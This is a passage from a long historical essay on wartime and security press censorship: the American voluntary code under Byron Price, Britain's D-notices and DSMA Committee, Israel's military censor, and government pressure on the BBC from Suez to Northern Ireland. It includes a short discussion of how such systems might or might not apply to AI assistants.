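The six people died after the last launch, although American officials could not have known that the attack was over. The silence probably helped end the attack, but it also hid the danger from the people most likely to encounter it. A general warning not to touch strange objects, with no places or dates, would have revealed much less to Japan than a news report. The office had already made a similar exception for weather. In March 1942, radio stations in Memphis could not discuss tornadoes that killed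 hundreds of people in the region, and Price's staff then changed the code to allow emergency bulletins.

### Sedition threats and the Black press

Price's promise to leave opinion alone did not bind the rest of the government. From early 1942 Roosevelt sent Biddle hostile press cuttings with notes asking, "What are you doing to stop this?" Biddle thought it unwise to prosecute unless a publication had direct links to the enemy or had interfered with recruiting. He recalled that the president had little interest in such distinctions and "wanted this anti-war talk stopped".

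In April, Biddle called a meeting about Social Justice, the antisemitic magazine of the Catholic priest Charles Coughlin, and several similar publications. Price and Sorrells attended. According to Sweeney, everyone there supported a plan to bar seditious magazines from the mail and perhaps prosecute them, with Price's office checking them for breaches of the code. The Post Office then suspended Social Justice from the mail, and the magazine closed that spring. The government had also barred The Masses from the mail in 1917.

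Black newspapers faced the threat too, although they supported the war. In February 1942 the Pittsburgh Courier began its "Double V" campaign, for victory over fascism abroad and over racism at home. The Courier and other Black papers reported on segregation in the army, employers who refused to hire Black workers for war production, and violence against Black soldiers. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wanted the papers prosecuted, and his agents visited several of them.

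In June 1942 John Sengstacke, publisher of the Chicago Defender, met with Attorney General Francis Biddle. By Sengstacke's later account, Biddle told him that the Black press was harming the war effort and threatened to charge its publishers with sedition. Sengstacke replied that the papers would not stop reporting discrimination, but would cooperate more if officials agreed to talk to their reporters. Biddle said he would not prosecute unless the papers became more critical, and the government never charged a Black newspaper with sedition during the war.

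This was jawboning, and its purpose was to control opinion. The articles that worried officials did not reveal ship movements or weapons, so the code gave publishers no reason to withhold them. But the code could not protect the publishers, because Price had no authority over the Justice Department or the FBI. The agreement also left the publishers under threat, and nobody can say how many articles they toned down or dropped as a result.

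### Why editors complied

Most journalists wanted the United States to win, and many were glad to have written rules. Time reported in 1942 that the press itself had pushed for a code because it was unsure what it could print. Editors also trusted Price, who had worked in news agencies for nearly 30 years and chose news executives as his deputies. They could accept losing a story if their rivals lost it too, so Price tried to treat everyone alike. His office even sent a letter when Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, described the weather in her newspaper column.

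Price could also shame offenders by naming them publicly, which his office did only once. In June 1942 a gossip columnist at the Philadelphia Daily News revealed a secret visit by the Soviet foreign minister, and Price named the paper in a press release. The paper suspended the columnist, who was still trying to get his job back three months later.

The Espionage Act's influence is harder to judge. During the war, the government considered only one breach of the code, the Midway story, serious enough to prosecute under the act, and that case failed. Time magazine thought that journalists risked being called enemies of their country as well as going to prison. Price also used the prospect of tougher rules. In an April 1942 speech, reprinted in Summers's *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (1942), he reminded editors that some Americans believed "compulsory censorship alone can do the job".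 Arthur Krock of the New York Times complained that the voluntary system "came to have the force of an imposed one".

The code's narrow scope probably mattered most, because the most serious threats to break it came when officials tried to hide too much. The June 1942 edition asked journalists not to disclose diplomatic talks prematurely. Eric Hodgins, a senior executive at Time, warned Price that he would follow his conscience if it conflicted with the code. Price admitted the wording was broad, and by December 1943 the clause covered only talks about military operations.

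A few months after Hodgins's warning, the New York Times made a stronger threat. The navy was hiding its losses in the Pacific, and Hanson Baldwin, the paper's military reporter, told Price in October 1942 that Japan had sunk three American cruisers and the aircraft carrier Wasp. He said some officers believed the secrecy was protecting incompetent commanders. He also brought a message from his publisher that the Times might lead the way in breaking the code. The navy announced the loss of the cruisers four days later. Price then told Admiral Ernest King, the navy's chief, that the code would not survive such secrecy, and King promised to release more. King withheld news of the Wasp because he had evidence that Japan was not sure the carrier had sunk. Once the navy became more open about its losses, the Times dropped its threat.

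### What the code protected and what it hid

People who worked with the system mostly praised it. Truman's *Citation Accompanying Medal for Merit Presented to Byron Price* (1946) honoured Price for trusting the press when the alternative was compulsory censorship. The American Civil Liberties Union said that wartime censorship had "raised almost no issues". Price's staff believed that the code had saved countless lives, but Sweeney notes that nobody can count how many ships were saved because newspapers withheld information.

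Price also let through news that embarrassed the army. In 1943 Pearson planned to tell his radio audience that General George Patton had slapped a soldier in a military hospital. Reporters in Sicily knew about it but had agreed to keep quiet at General Dwight Eisenhower's request. Price disliked the story but did not try to stop it, because it gave away no military secret.

The rule about the president's travels is the strongest evidence against the code. It had a real purpose, since an enemy who knew Roosevelt's route could have tried to kill him. But the White House was the only appropriate authority for such news, so the president in effect censored stories about himself. In September 1942 he toured factories for two weeks and was seen by tens of thousands of people, but the press reported almost nothing until he was back. He used the same rule to hide frequent weekends at his family home.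 It may also have helped him conceal his failing health during the 1944 election campaign, when voters had an obvious interest in knowing about it. Price, who could overrule a general's request but not the president's, wrote privately that Roosevelt had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation.

In December 1945 Price sent his final report to President Harry Truman. According to the Evening Post's *Must Be Limited* (1945), he argued that voluntary censorship had worked as well as the compulsory systems in Britain and Canada, where many violations had gone unpunished because the public would not have supported punishment. He advised that censorship should exist only in wartime and never touch editorial opinion or criticism, because otherwise the press would lose respect for the censors and the system would collapse. Time quoted him as saying that censorship had to "hold to the single purpose"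 of keeping dangerous information from the enemy. He also advised that "no one who does not dislike censorship should ever be permitted to exercise ..."

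## Britain's defence notices and Israel's military censor

No law obliged British editors in wartime to show a story to a censor before printing it, although Byron Price counted Britain among the countries with compulsory press censorship. Since 1912, a committee that includes representatives of the press has asked British editors to keep military secrets, and the official who gives its advice today cannot punish anyone. Israel requires journalists to submit articles on security to the military censor before publication, under regulations it inherited from British rule. Editors in both countries accepted some control in the hope of avoiding stricter control.

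### Britain's notices in two world wars

In 1911 Parliament passed an Official Secrets Act that made it a crime to pass on or receive official information without permission. The next year the Admiralty and the War Office formed a joint committee with the press to agree on what newspapers should leave out. Its requests became known as D-notices, or defence notices. During the First World War a government Press Bureau sent them out, and editors who ignored them risked prosecution under emergency law.

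Britain used a similar system in the Second World War. Defence notices listed sensitive subjects, and editors could submit doubtful stories to the censors at the Ministry of Information. Submission was voluntary, but publishing military information that might help the enemy was an offence under the wartime Defence Regulations. Editors who submitted a story and made the censors' cuts were in practice safe from prosecution. The American code of 1942 did not offer as clear a legal protection in return for submission.

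The government had a separate power to suppress opinion. Regulation 2D, introduced in May 1940, let the home secretary ban a newspaper without a court's approval if he believed it systematically published material likely to stir up opposition to the war. On 21 January 1941 Home Secretary Herbert Morrison used it to close the Daily Worker, the Communist Party's newspaper, which called the war imperialist and campaigned for deeper air-raid shelters. Morrison accused it of undermining people's will to fight, not of giving away secrets. British Communists began to support the war after Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, but Morrison kept the ban in place for more than another year, until August 1942.

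The Daily Mirror supported the war throughout but attacked how ministers and generals were running it. In March 1942 it printed a cartoon by Philip Zec of a torpedoed sailor clinging to a raft, with a caption about a penny rise in the price of petrol. Zec said he meant that nobody should waste petrol because sailors died bringing it to Britain. Ministers thought he was accusing oil companies of profiting from sailors' deaths. On 19 March Morrison told the House of Commons that he had warned the Mirror he would use Regulation 2D if it continued. The Daily Worker was still closed, so the Mirror's managers had good reason to take the threat seriously. Several MPs and newspapers protested, and Morrison never closed the Mirror, but it toned down its criticism.

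### The committee today

The peacetime committee resumed its work in 1945 and, after several changes of name, became the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee in 2015. Its *How the system works* lists a senior Ministry of Defence official as chairman, four more members from government departments, and 17 members nominated by the media. The media members come from newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies, and magazine and book publishers, and officials cannot issue a notice without their consent. That veto is probably the best safeguard against a government using the notices to suppress criticism.

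There are five standing notices, which the DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* summarises. They ask the media to seek advice before disclosing details of:

- military operations, plans and capabilities
- nuclear and other weapons
- special forces, intelligence agencies and counter-terrorism units, including their methods and communications
- sensitive sites
- people in sensitive jobs and their families

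All of these come under operational secrecy. The DSMA Committee's *About the system* adds that public discussion of defence policy is welcome as long as it does not reveal damaging details.

An editor with a doubtful story contacts the committee's secretary, the retired brigadier Geoffrey Dodds, or whichever of his two deputies is on duty. The adviser compares the story with the notices, consults officials if necessary and suggests what to leave out. The conversation stays confidential. He may advise only on national security, so he cannot object to a story because it would embarrass a minister. Officials can also start the process. The DSMA Committee's *How does the DSMA-Notice Secretary know when his advice is needed?* gives the example of an intelligence agency discovering that a television company has filmed something that could endanger its agents. The secretary can send all editors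 a confidential letter if the matter is urgent.

The notices do not apply to information that is already widely available. The committee judges this partly by whether major news organisations have carried it and partly by how prominently it appears on the main search engines. In *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, Dodds told Allison that if American media identify a British soldier, he can no longer advise British media to withhold the name.

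The system handles few cases. The secretariat received 52 requests for advice in the six months to mid-April 2026, of which only 19 came from the media and the rest from officials and members of the public (DSMA Committee, 2026). In the previous six months it received 59 requests, including 21 from the media (DSMA Committee, 2025). Special forces were the most common subject in that earlier period, with 16 requests. A public inquiry was examining alleged unlawful killings by British troops in Afghanistan at the time, so the public had a strong claim to know more about the subject on which editors and officials most often sought advice.

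The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) describe how the advice worked in three cases. In one, after activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton in June 2025, journalists found weak points in the fences of other airfields, partly by using Google Earth images. Dodds advised against showing exactly where the weak points were, since families lived on the bases and another group might copy the break-in. The editor published the story but withheld the names of the airfields and the locations of the weak points on the images.

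Another journalist was writing about how intelligence agencies had gathered evidence against two British men accused of spying for China. The failure to prosecute them had become a political controversy. Dodds advised leaving out the agencies' methods, the journalist eventually agreed, and the article never appeared. The discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the article could still have been useful without those details. The third case, a leak of personal data about Afghans, also went to court.

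### When editors ignore the advice

The DSMA Committee's *What powers do the DSMA-Notice Secretary/Committee have?* answers "None, except those of argument and persuasion." Dodds told Allison that some journalists publish against his advice and face no penalty from the committee. He thinks journalists would stop talking to him if he could punish them. But secrecy laws still apply to journalists whether or not they have asked for advice, and ministers can go to court or criticise a newspaper in public.

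In 1967 Harold Wilson, then prime minister, treated the voluntary D-notice code as though it were a law and claimed the right to interpret it himself. That February the Daily Express had reported that officials were collecting copies of private cables sent abroad and letting the security services inspect them. Wilson accused the paper of breaching two D-notices. An inquiry under the judge Lord Radcliffe found that it had not, but the government rejected the finding.

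The system faced a harder test in June 2013, when the Guardian and other newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. According to Dodds, the media organisations did not consult the committee for about two weeks, though he called their later consultation "very good". The committee did not act, but other officials threatened the Guardian with legal action. That July the paper's staff destroyed the London computers that held its copies of the documents, while technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, watched. The paper had other copies in the United States and continued reporting from there.

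In the Afghan case, the government went beyond voluntary restraint. The Ministry of Defence had accidentally released personal details of thousands of Afghans seeking refuge in Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. A journalist who found out took the committee's advice not to publish, but the government still applied for an injunction, a form of prior restraint. The judge went further and granted a super-injunction, which also banned reporting of the order itself. It lasted from September 2023 to July 2025. The DSMA Committee recorded the acting chairman's view that this gave the government time to move most of the people at risk to safety. But the order also hid a large relocation programme from voters and nearly all of Parliament. Dodds stressed that his office had played no part in obtaining the order.

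### Israel's regulations and the editors' agreement

British authorities in Palestine issued the Defence (Emergency) Regulations in 1945, when Jewish armed groups were fighting to end British rule. Israel kept them after independence in 1948. The regulations let a censor ban anything he thought likely to harm defence, public safety or public order, and require publishers to submit material in advance. They also let officials close newspapers. "Public order" was broad enough to cover political opinion as well as military facts.

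In 1949 the Editors' Committee of Israel's leading newspapers negotiated softer terms with the army. The editors agreed to submit articles on listed security subjects. In return, the army agreed not to censor political opinion and to use the agreement's procedures before resorting to the harsher powers in the regulations. If an editor disputed a cut, a panel of one member each from the press, the army and the public heard the case. The parties revised the agreement several times and extended it to more of the media in 1996.

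The agreement protected only the publications it covered. After 1967, Palestinian newspapers in East Jerusalem had to submit everything they wanted to print. In 1984 the daily Hadashot, which had not joined the Editors' Committee, reported without the censor's approval that the defence minister had ordered an inquiry into the deaths of two Palestinian bus hijackers. Security agents had killed both men after capturing them. The authorities closed the paper for four days. News of the inquiry would have been of little use to an enemy, but it was very awkward for the security service.

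Israel's Supreme Court narrowed the censor's power in January 1989, in the case of Meir Schnitzer, editor of the Tel Aviv weekly Ha'ir. The censor had cut passages from an article that criticised the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and reported that he would soon be replaced. The censor argued that the criticism would harm the agency's work and that publishing the date of the change would put its head in danger. Justice Aharon Barak ruled that the censor could stop a publication only if there was a "near certainty" that it would cause real harm to state security. He found that neither argument met this test and struck down the ban. Under this ruling, the censor cannot ban an article merely because it might help an enemy.

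The test still applies, according to *15 articles par jour*, the Université populaire de Toulouse's French translation of an article by Haggai Matar, executive director of the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine. But the censor, a unit of military intelligence, has a long list of security subjects, including troop locations, places missiles hit, undisclosed arms deals and administrative detention, which is imprisonment without trial. Editors decide which articles fall under these subjects, and if they publish one without approval, the censor can demand its removal. The law also allows fines, closure and prosecution, although Index on Censorship's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade* (2024) found no known recent use of these penalties.

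Israeli editors are not allowed to tell their audience that the censor has changed a text, or by how much. They cannot leave a blank column, and the remaining text has to read as though nothing is missing. A careful reader can sometimes still guess that something was removed. CJR's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026) cites an August 2025 article in the Israeli outlet Walla reporting that the prime minister's office at military headquarters in Tel Aviv was unusable and needed renovation. The article, which appeared after a round of fighting with Iran, did not explain why.

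### The rules in the wars since 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the censor sent the media an order in English that barred reporting on eight subjects. They included weapons the army was using, hostages and leaks from the security cabinet, according to The Intercept (2023). Michael Omer-Man, a former editor-in-chief of +972 Magazine, said he had never seen such instructions from the censor. Details about hostages or weapons could have helped Hamas, but a cabinet leak could as easily reveal a disagreement among ministers as a military plan.

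The censor strictly limited reporting during the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026, especially on where missiles had landed. The military reason was sound, since Iran could use such reports to correct its aim, much as Japan could have learned from American reports about its balloon bombs. In 2025 the censor made the newspaper Haaretz take down a column that described where Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv. Matar also writes that police, municipal inspectors and sometimes civilians obstructed reporters near impact sites, particularly Arab and foreign journalists.

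In March 2026 the chief censor, Brigadier General Netanel Kula, told the press to get clearance for reports on subjects including munitions stocks, aircraft readiness and weaknesses in Israel's defences. On 3 March the CNN presenter Erin Burnett, broadcasting from Tel Aviv, said the Israeli government did not want viewers to see where its interceptor missiles were coming from. CNN told CJR that it followed this rule to protect sensitive military information but still reported every Iranian strike and kept full editorial control.

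Mairav Zonszein of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told CJR that the censor also helped the military present the campaign against Iran as a success. Showing successful interceptions while hiding successful Iranian strikes on military targets could give the public too hopeful a picture of the war, even if the censor had a military reason for every cut and banned no opinions.

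Some interventions are harder to defend on military grounds. According to Matar, three months after Kula took over in 2025, reports emerged that he had blocked coverage of a property that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's son had bought abroad. Concern for the son's safety could explain withholding the address, but not blocking all reports of the purchase. Meanwhile, the far-right Channel 14 went unpunished for repeatedly broadcasting sensitive battle plans and details of intelligence tools, which security officials believed had caused "real harm". If the censor enforces the rules selectively, outlets close to the government can risk publishing material that its critics cannot.

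Ministers have also tried to stop reports that the censor was unwilling to block. In November 2026 Defence Minister Israel Katz demanded that the public broadcaster Kan drop a report on the army's use of human shields in Gaza. He argued that it would damage soldiers' "good name" and expose them to legal risks, according to The Times of Israel's *Defense minister seeks to censor Kan report* (2026). The censor had probably cleared the report already. Katz cited reputation and prosecution rather than information an enemy could use, and under the near-certainty test the censor cannot ban a report for those reasons.

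### What the counts show

+972 Magazine has collected the censor's annual figures since 2011 and now obtains them with the Movement for Freedom of Information, an Israeli campaign group. In 2023 the censor banned 613 articles and cut parts of another 2,703. The magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* reported that both numbers more than doubled in 2024. Both fell in 2025.

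| Period | Submitted | Banned | Partly cut | Share banned or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2011 to 2023 | just under 12,000 | about 320 | about 2,300 | about 22% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

Oren Persico of The Seventh Eye, an Israeli magazine about the media, told CJR that the numbers rose partly because the country was fighting more wars and "there are just more things to censor". That explains why editors submitted more articles, but the censor also stopped or cut a larger share of them. The articles may have contained more sensitive detail, or the censor may have become stricter. Readers can't tell which from the published figures, because the censor refuses to break them down by outlet or reason. It is exempt from the freedom of information law and answers only some of the magazine's questions.

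The totals also leave out articles that editors never submitted and stories that reporters never wrote. But they do show that the Israeli system handles much more work than the British one. In the year to April 2026, British media asked the DSMA secretariat for advice 40 times.

### Harsher law or self-censorship

The DSMA Committee says its members believe a voluntary system is best. The system's defenders argue that editors who can check a detail in private are less likely to publish something dangerous, which gives ministers less reason to seek new laws or injunctions. The airfield story supports the first part of this argument, but the Afghan injunction weakens the second, since the government went to court even though the journalist had followed the advice.

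Israel's agreement gave editors better terms than the 1945 regulations. Its supporters also point out that a journalist who clears an article with the censor has little reason to fear prosecution over it. Persico adds that many Israelis are so worried about helping the enemy that they "would rather have a harsher censorship", so abolishing the office might not make the press freer. Yet the agreement has not prevented other forms of pressure. The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Under the radar* (2025) describes ministers trying to ban critical outlets permanently, weaken public broadcasting and steer government advertising towards friendly media.

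Critics say that journalists who work with a censor for years learn to censor themselves. When Sima Vaknin-Gil left office after ten years as Israel's chief censor, she spoke to Baz (2015) for The Seventh Eye about the "Pavlovian conditioning" of journalists. She also said the censor held "crazy power" and asked what would happen if she decided to run riot the next day. Gideon Levy, a columnist at Haaretz, told CJR that reporters now boast of the censor's approval "as if it's a source of pride".

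The worst gaps in Israeli coverage, however, may have little to do with the censor. Levy says Israeli media showed almost nothing of the suffering in Gaza, although "nobody asked the media not to show it". Matar agrees that journalists remain largely free to cover such subjects and mostly choose not to. Anat Saragusti, an Israeli press freedom advocate, told Index on Censorship that the country was still coming to terms with the attacks of October 2023, and that the army supplied much of the material on air. Viewers' hostility and dependence on army footage could lead the media to omit the same subjects even without a censor. Because the media are banned from revealing the censor's cuts, audiences cannot tell whether the censor or an editor left a subject out.

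### Technology platforms and AI developers

The DSMA Committee has tried to bring technology companies into its system. Dodds told Allison that several social media firms had listened politely, but the idea "never got movement further up the chain". Techdirt's *UK Military Censors Dismayed US Tech Companies Won't Do More Censoring*, citing Politico, reports that Google, Meta and X repeatedly rebuffed the committee. Dodds had suggested that platforms look for material covered by the notices, as they do for images of child abuse, and then ask for advice. Techdirt objects that companies cannot check every post against the security concerns of dozens of governments, and that a committee run by a defence official is hardly independent. The firms had no legal duty to cooperate and, unlike British editors, were not represented on the committee.

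In 2016, Israel's military censor began asking some bloggers and Facebook page administrators to submit posts on security before publication. Its staff also monitored social networks during 2023. Requests to the platforms usually come from a different office, the state attorney's cyber unit, which asks companies to remove posts it considers unlawful.

There is no public record of either the DSMA Committee or the Israeli censor approaching an AI developer about what its assistant says. Dodds attended a discussion of AI regulation in October 2025 and later an event on editorial standards and AI, but no request to a developer appears in the committee's summaries. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no approach was made, especially in Israel, where the censor discloses little.

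Neither system would transfer easily to AI assistants. An editor can ring Dodds about one story, but a developer would have to turn five broad notices into training or a filter that also covers questions nobody has asked yet. The exception for widely available information would exempt much of what a model has learned from the web. But the airfield case shows that officials can worry about public facts when someone compiles them. Anyone could look at the fences on Google Earth, yet the editor agreed not to publish a guide to the weak ones. An assistant that can search maps and images might compile such a guide for a single user, with no editor to discuss it with officials first.

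## The BBC at Suez, in the Falklands and under the 1988 broadcasting ban

Britain's defence notices cover only military secrets, so ministers who disliked how the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) covered a war had to press it directly. The BBC is the closest precedent for an AI developer with a neutrality policy (its own rule for treating the sides of a dispute fairly). Its audience includes supporters and opponents of any war, and it has promised since the 1920s to treat them impartially. But ministers appointed its governors, controlled its income and could veto its programmes, as Dupéré notes in *BBC Independence and Impartiality*.

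Ministers rarely needed their veto over BBC broadcasts. In December 1954 the Postmaster General, the minister then responsible for broadcasting, demanded to see the script of any programme about nuclear weapons and hinted that he might use his formal powers. *Low Conspiracy?* (Goodwin, 2005) traced what followed through BBC and government archives. The BBC's chairman, Sir Alexander Cadogan, protested in writing that such control would be "unprecedented in peace-time". On the same day, BBC managers noted that they would broadcast nothing about atomic weapons for the time being. In February the defence minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested filing the letters away and continuing by informal contact, and Cadogan agreed. The public knew nothing about this jawboning.

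### Suez: the concessions of August 1956

President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956. Britain and France owned most of the company, and Prime Minister Anthony Eden wanted a united public behind him while he threatened to use force. The media reported little about troop movements, which three defence notices had asked them to keep secret, and Eden's complaints to the BBC were instead about opinion.

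On 10 August BBC managers hesitated to give television time to Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, who supported Eden. Eden telephoned Cadogan, who had once been his senior official at the Foreign Office and was a director of the canal company. Cadogan told the BBC's director-general, Sir Ian Jacob, to agree "no matter what our traditions and inhibitions might be", and Menzies made the broadcast.

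Five days later a radio programme on the crisis included a recording of Major Salah Salem, an Egyptian newspaper editor who supported Nasser. One minister thought it an outrage to broadcast "a notorious enemy". Eden telephoned Cadogan again, then wrote to him that the government had no intention of interfering with the BBC's freedom. Cadogan privately thought the complaint trivial, but he promised that the BBC would broadcast no more programmes of this sort, apart from straight news, while an international conference on the canal met in London.

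Eden also called Jacob back from holiday. Eden's civil servants had prepared an answer in case Jacob mentioned the BBC's duty to balance opinions. The canal was a matter of life or death, they wrote, and "a nation cannot regard life and death as of equal value". Charles Hill, by then Postmaster General, advised Eden that the government's legal powers were too limited to shape programmes and that informal consultation usually worked. He cited the talks about nuclear weapons as an example.

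The Labour opposition had not yet turned against Eden and had declined to answer his first broadcast on the crisis. The BBC judged impartiality largely by the positions of the two main parties, which gave little protection to views that neither held. Dupéré quotes minutes of a governors' meeting on 13 September that record the view that the BBC should "do nothing to underline the existence of party division".

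### Gaitskell's reply

By the autumn the parties had split. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, and British aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields two days later. On 3 November Eden went on air to defend what he called a "police action", and the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, claimed a right of reply.

The BBC and the main parties had already agreed that the opposition could ask to answer a minister's broadcast if it was controversial, and that the BBC's governors would decide, as Eden told the Commons (Hansard, 1956). Edward Heath, the government's chief whip, argued that Eden's talk had been as uncontroversial as possible, but said the government would not object if the governors disagreed. The governors let Gaitskell speak the next night.

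Mansell (1982), a former head of the BBC's overseas services, writes in his history *Let Truth Be Told* that the speech went out on every domestic channel and, at the same time, on the overseas service in English, so British troops in Cyprus could hear it as they left for Egypt. Eden's press adviser, William Clark, wanted the more "inflammatory" passages kept out of the Arabic broadcasts, but the Arabic Service reported the speech in full.

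The rule helped the BBC because everyone had accepted it before the war. The governors did not have to defend a new principle while troops were at sea, and ministers could not easily call the reply disloyal after agreeing to the procedure.

Conservative MPs attacked the BBC in a debate on 14 November (Hansard, 1956). Peter Rawlinson conceded that the BBC had probably given each side equal time, but he objected to "matters of selection", tone and adjectives, and to overseas press reviews that quoted every day from the Manchester Guardian, a small newspaper strongly opposed to the war. He thought such broadcasts could sow doubt among soldiers about to fight, and that overseas services "should speak in the name of the Government". Patrick Gordon Walker replied for Labour that most of the world did oppose the invasion, and that the BBC could have hidden this only by choosing its interviews selectively.

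Rawlinson's point about troops was the closest the government's side came to a military argument, but Gaitskell's speech and the press reviews revealed nothing to Egypt about British plans. Mansell adds that commanders in Cyprus never raised the matter with a BBC official who was there, and that the troops could read similar criticism in the Daily Mirror. Rawlinson's complaint about tone is harder to answer, because equal airtime does not prevent slanted reporting. The governors investigated and called the charges of bias "groundless", but they were judging their own staff.

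### The threatened cut and the liaison officer

The government had more control over the External Services, which broadcast abroad, because it paid for them with an annual grant of more than £5 million. On 25 October, shortly before the invasion, the Foreign Office minister Anthony Nutting told Jacob that the government was dissatisfied with the services and made clear that it would cut the grant by £1 million as a punishment. The next day, after Cadogan and Jacob had seen another minister, R. A. Butler, the BBC heard that the cut would be halved, but it never received the letter confirming this.

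Ministers closed seven language services in 1957, mostly for Western Europe. But they also doubled the Arabic Service's hours and slightly raised overall spending on overseas broadcasts, so by then they seem to have been changing priorities more than punishing the BBC.

At the same October meeting, Nutting announced that a Foreign Office liaison officer would work inside the External Services' headquarters. Under considerable pressure, the BBC accepted this as an experiment. Ministers said the officer would improve consultation and leave the BBC responsible for its programmes. But the first officer, who was temporary, began by checking whether the Arabic Service's output was suitable for a government propaganda station, and decided that it was not. When an MP suggested in February 1957 that the timing proved an attempt to apply pressure, a minister replied that it was "conclusive proof of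 nothing" (Hansard, 1957). After criticism in Parliament and the press, the Foreign Office soon recalled the permanent officer, J. L. B. Titchener.

The officer seems to have changed little, because BBC editors already knew what the government wanted and did not intend to provide it. On 31 October the Manchester Guardian called the attack on Egypt "an act of folly". J. B. Clark, who ran the External Services, insisted on including those words in the overseas press review. He reasoned that listeners abroad would learn of the opposition at home anyway, and would stop trusting the BBC if it had hidden the opposition from them. This time Cadogan supported him.

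Clark was trying to avoid what happened at the government's own station. On 30 October officials took over an Arabic station in Cyprus and renamed it the Voice of Britain. They removed its director at bayonet point, and nearly all its Arab staff refused to work for them. The station closed after four months. Mansell writes that it achieved little because its propaganda was so obvious.

Eden may have considered taking over the BBC too. Harman Grisewood, a senior BBC official, said William Clark had told him that the prime minister had ordered a legal instrument for the purpose. Another BBC official also remembered hearing this from Clark, but both accounts depend on Clark, who may have exaggerated. Dupéré repeats Clark's claim without questioning it. Jacob doubted that matters had gone so far, because the small group of ministers running Suez policy would have had to win over the rest of the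 cabinet.

In 1973 a BBC director-general described the pressures over Suez as "successfully resisted". That is fair for November, by which time half of Parliament opposed the war and an agreed rule required the BBC to broadcast the other side. But in August, when the parties broadly agreed and Eden telephoned in private, the BBC gave way. Chignell, in *BBC radio news and current affairs and the Suez crisis*, takes a kinder view of the coverage than many historians, but still finds the main radio current affairs programme "tentative".

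### The Falklands: "the British" and "our boys"

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Britain sent a naval force to recapture them. Reporters with the fleet depended on the military to send their stories home, so the military could censor operational details at the source. Lee-Wright (2013), a former BBC producer, observes in the memoir *The BBC* that the military could not control the language broadcasters in London used.

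The BBC told its journalists to avoid "our" when they meant British. The reason given in the guidance was "We are not Britain, we are the BBC," according to The Conversation's *Who do they think we are*. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher complained in the Commons on 6 May that some commentators reported what the Argentines did and then what "the British" did. She said the two sides seemed to be treated "almost as equals", and that this gave offence (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *House of Commons PQs*). One MP called the presenter Peter Snow "almost treasonable" for questioning the accuracy of British reports.

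On 10 May the current affairs programme Panorama broadcast critics of the war, including the Labour MPs Tam Dalyell and George Foulkes. The former Conservative minister Sally Oppenheim told the Commons the next day that most of it was an "odious, subversive, travesty", and another Conservative spoke of "a sort of treachery". Thatcher said she shared the concern, but Hansard records that she also said, "It is our pride that we have no censorship". When the Labour leader, Michael Foot, defended the BBC, she replied that politicians were equally free to say what they thought of broadcasters.

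Thatcher was entitled to criticise the BBC. But her government appointed its governors and could restrict its income, so her criticism carried a threat that a viewer's angry letter did not. She also urged the public to write letters of complaint. Conservative backbenchers then summoned the BBC's chairman, George Howard, and its director-general, Alasdair Milne, and gave them what Lee-Wright calls "a severe roasting". In August Thatcher barred ministers and officials from taking part in a *Panorama* programme about how the Ministry of Defence had handled information during the war, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Broadcasting* (2012).

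No minister ordered the BBC to change its wording or drop a programme, and its neutrality policy was enough to keep the critics on air. In defending itself, the BBC also conceded that its neutrality had limits. Thatcher told Parliament that the chairman had assured her it was "not neutral on this point".

### Impartiality as a political choice

Many of the BBC's critics thought that treating Britain and its enemy alike was a political choice, though they did not accuse the BBC of getting facts wrong. Argentina had started the war, and the United Nations Security Council had demanded that it withdraw. If a newsreader describes both armies in the same flat tone, listeners may conclude that both causes are equally good. Listeners also learn something about where a newsreader stands from the choice not to say "our".

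The critics were right that every choice of words involves judgment, but this does not justify everything they asked for. A reporter can say plainly who invaded and what the United Nations decided, and still call the troops British. "Our boys" is also a political choice, because it implies that the whole audience supports the war.

Suez makes the objection harder to apply, because much of Britain and most of the world thought Britain was the aggressor. The BBC reported how divided Britain was. If it had sided with whichever country had been attacked, it would have had to broadcast against its own government, and siding with Britain would have meant hiding the division.

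The BBC's impartiality was also more limited to British opinion than its critics acknowledged. In 1956 it defended one British party's right to answer another, but Egyptians had no comparable right, and Cadogan had promised to keep people like Salem off air during the London conference. In practice the BBC chose which disagreements to balance, and it gave most weight to those inside Parliament.

Its wording has since become looser. In 2014 the Today programme discussed what "we" had achieved in Afghanistan since "our troops" first went in.

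### Northern Ireland: a request in 1985

During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule, and loyalist groups used violence to keep it. Sinn Féin, a legal party with elected councillors, was the IRA's political ally. Thatcher argued that television gave terrorists "the oxygen of publicity".

In the summer of 1985 the BBC planned to show *At the Edge of the Union*, a documentary featuring Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin and Gregory Campbell, a unionist politician. Home Secretary Leon Brittan wrote to ask the BBC not to broadcast it. The governors watched the film before broadcast, which was unusual, and withdrew it while Director-General Alasdair Milne was on holiday in Scandinavia. BBC staff went on strike for a day, and the film later aired with only minor changes, according to The Journal.

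Brittan gave no legal order, so the governors were free to refuse, as they had been over Gaitskell's reply. But this time they had no rule agreed in advance on who could speak, and they had less political support because neither main party wanted to be seen as defending Sinn Féin.

The BBC also withdrew Lee-Wright's film about trials in Northern Ireland that relied on informers. Its lawyers and editors had cleared the film, but a senior manager told the press it was "unready for transmission". Viewers who believed him had no reason to suspect political pressure. The BBC eventually showed this film too.

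### The ban of 1988

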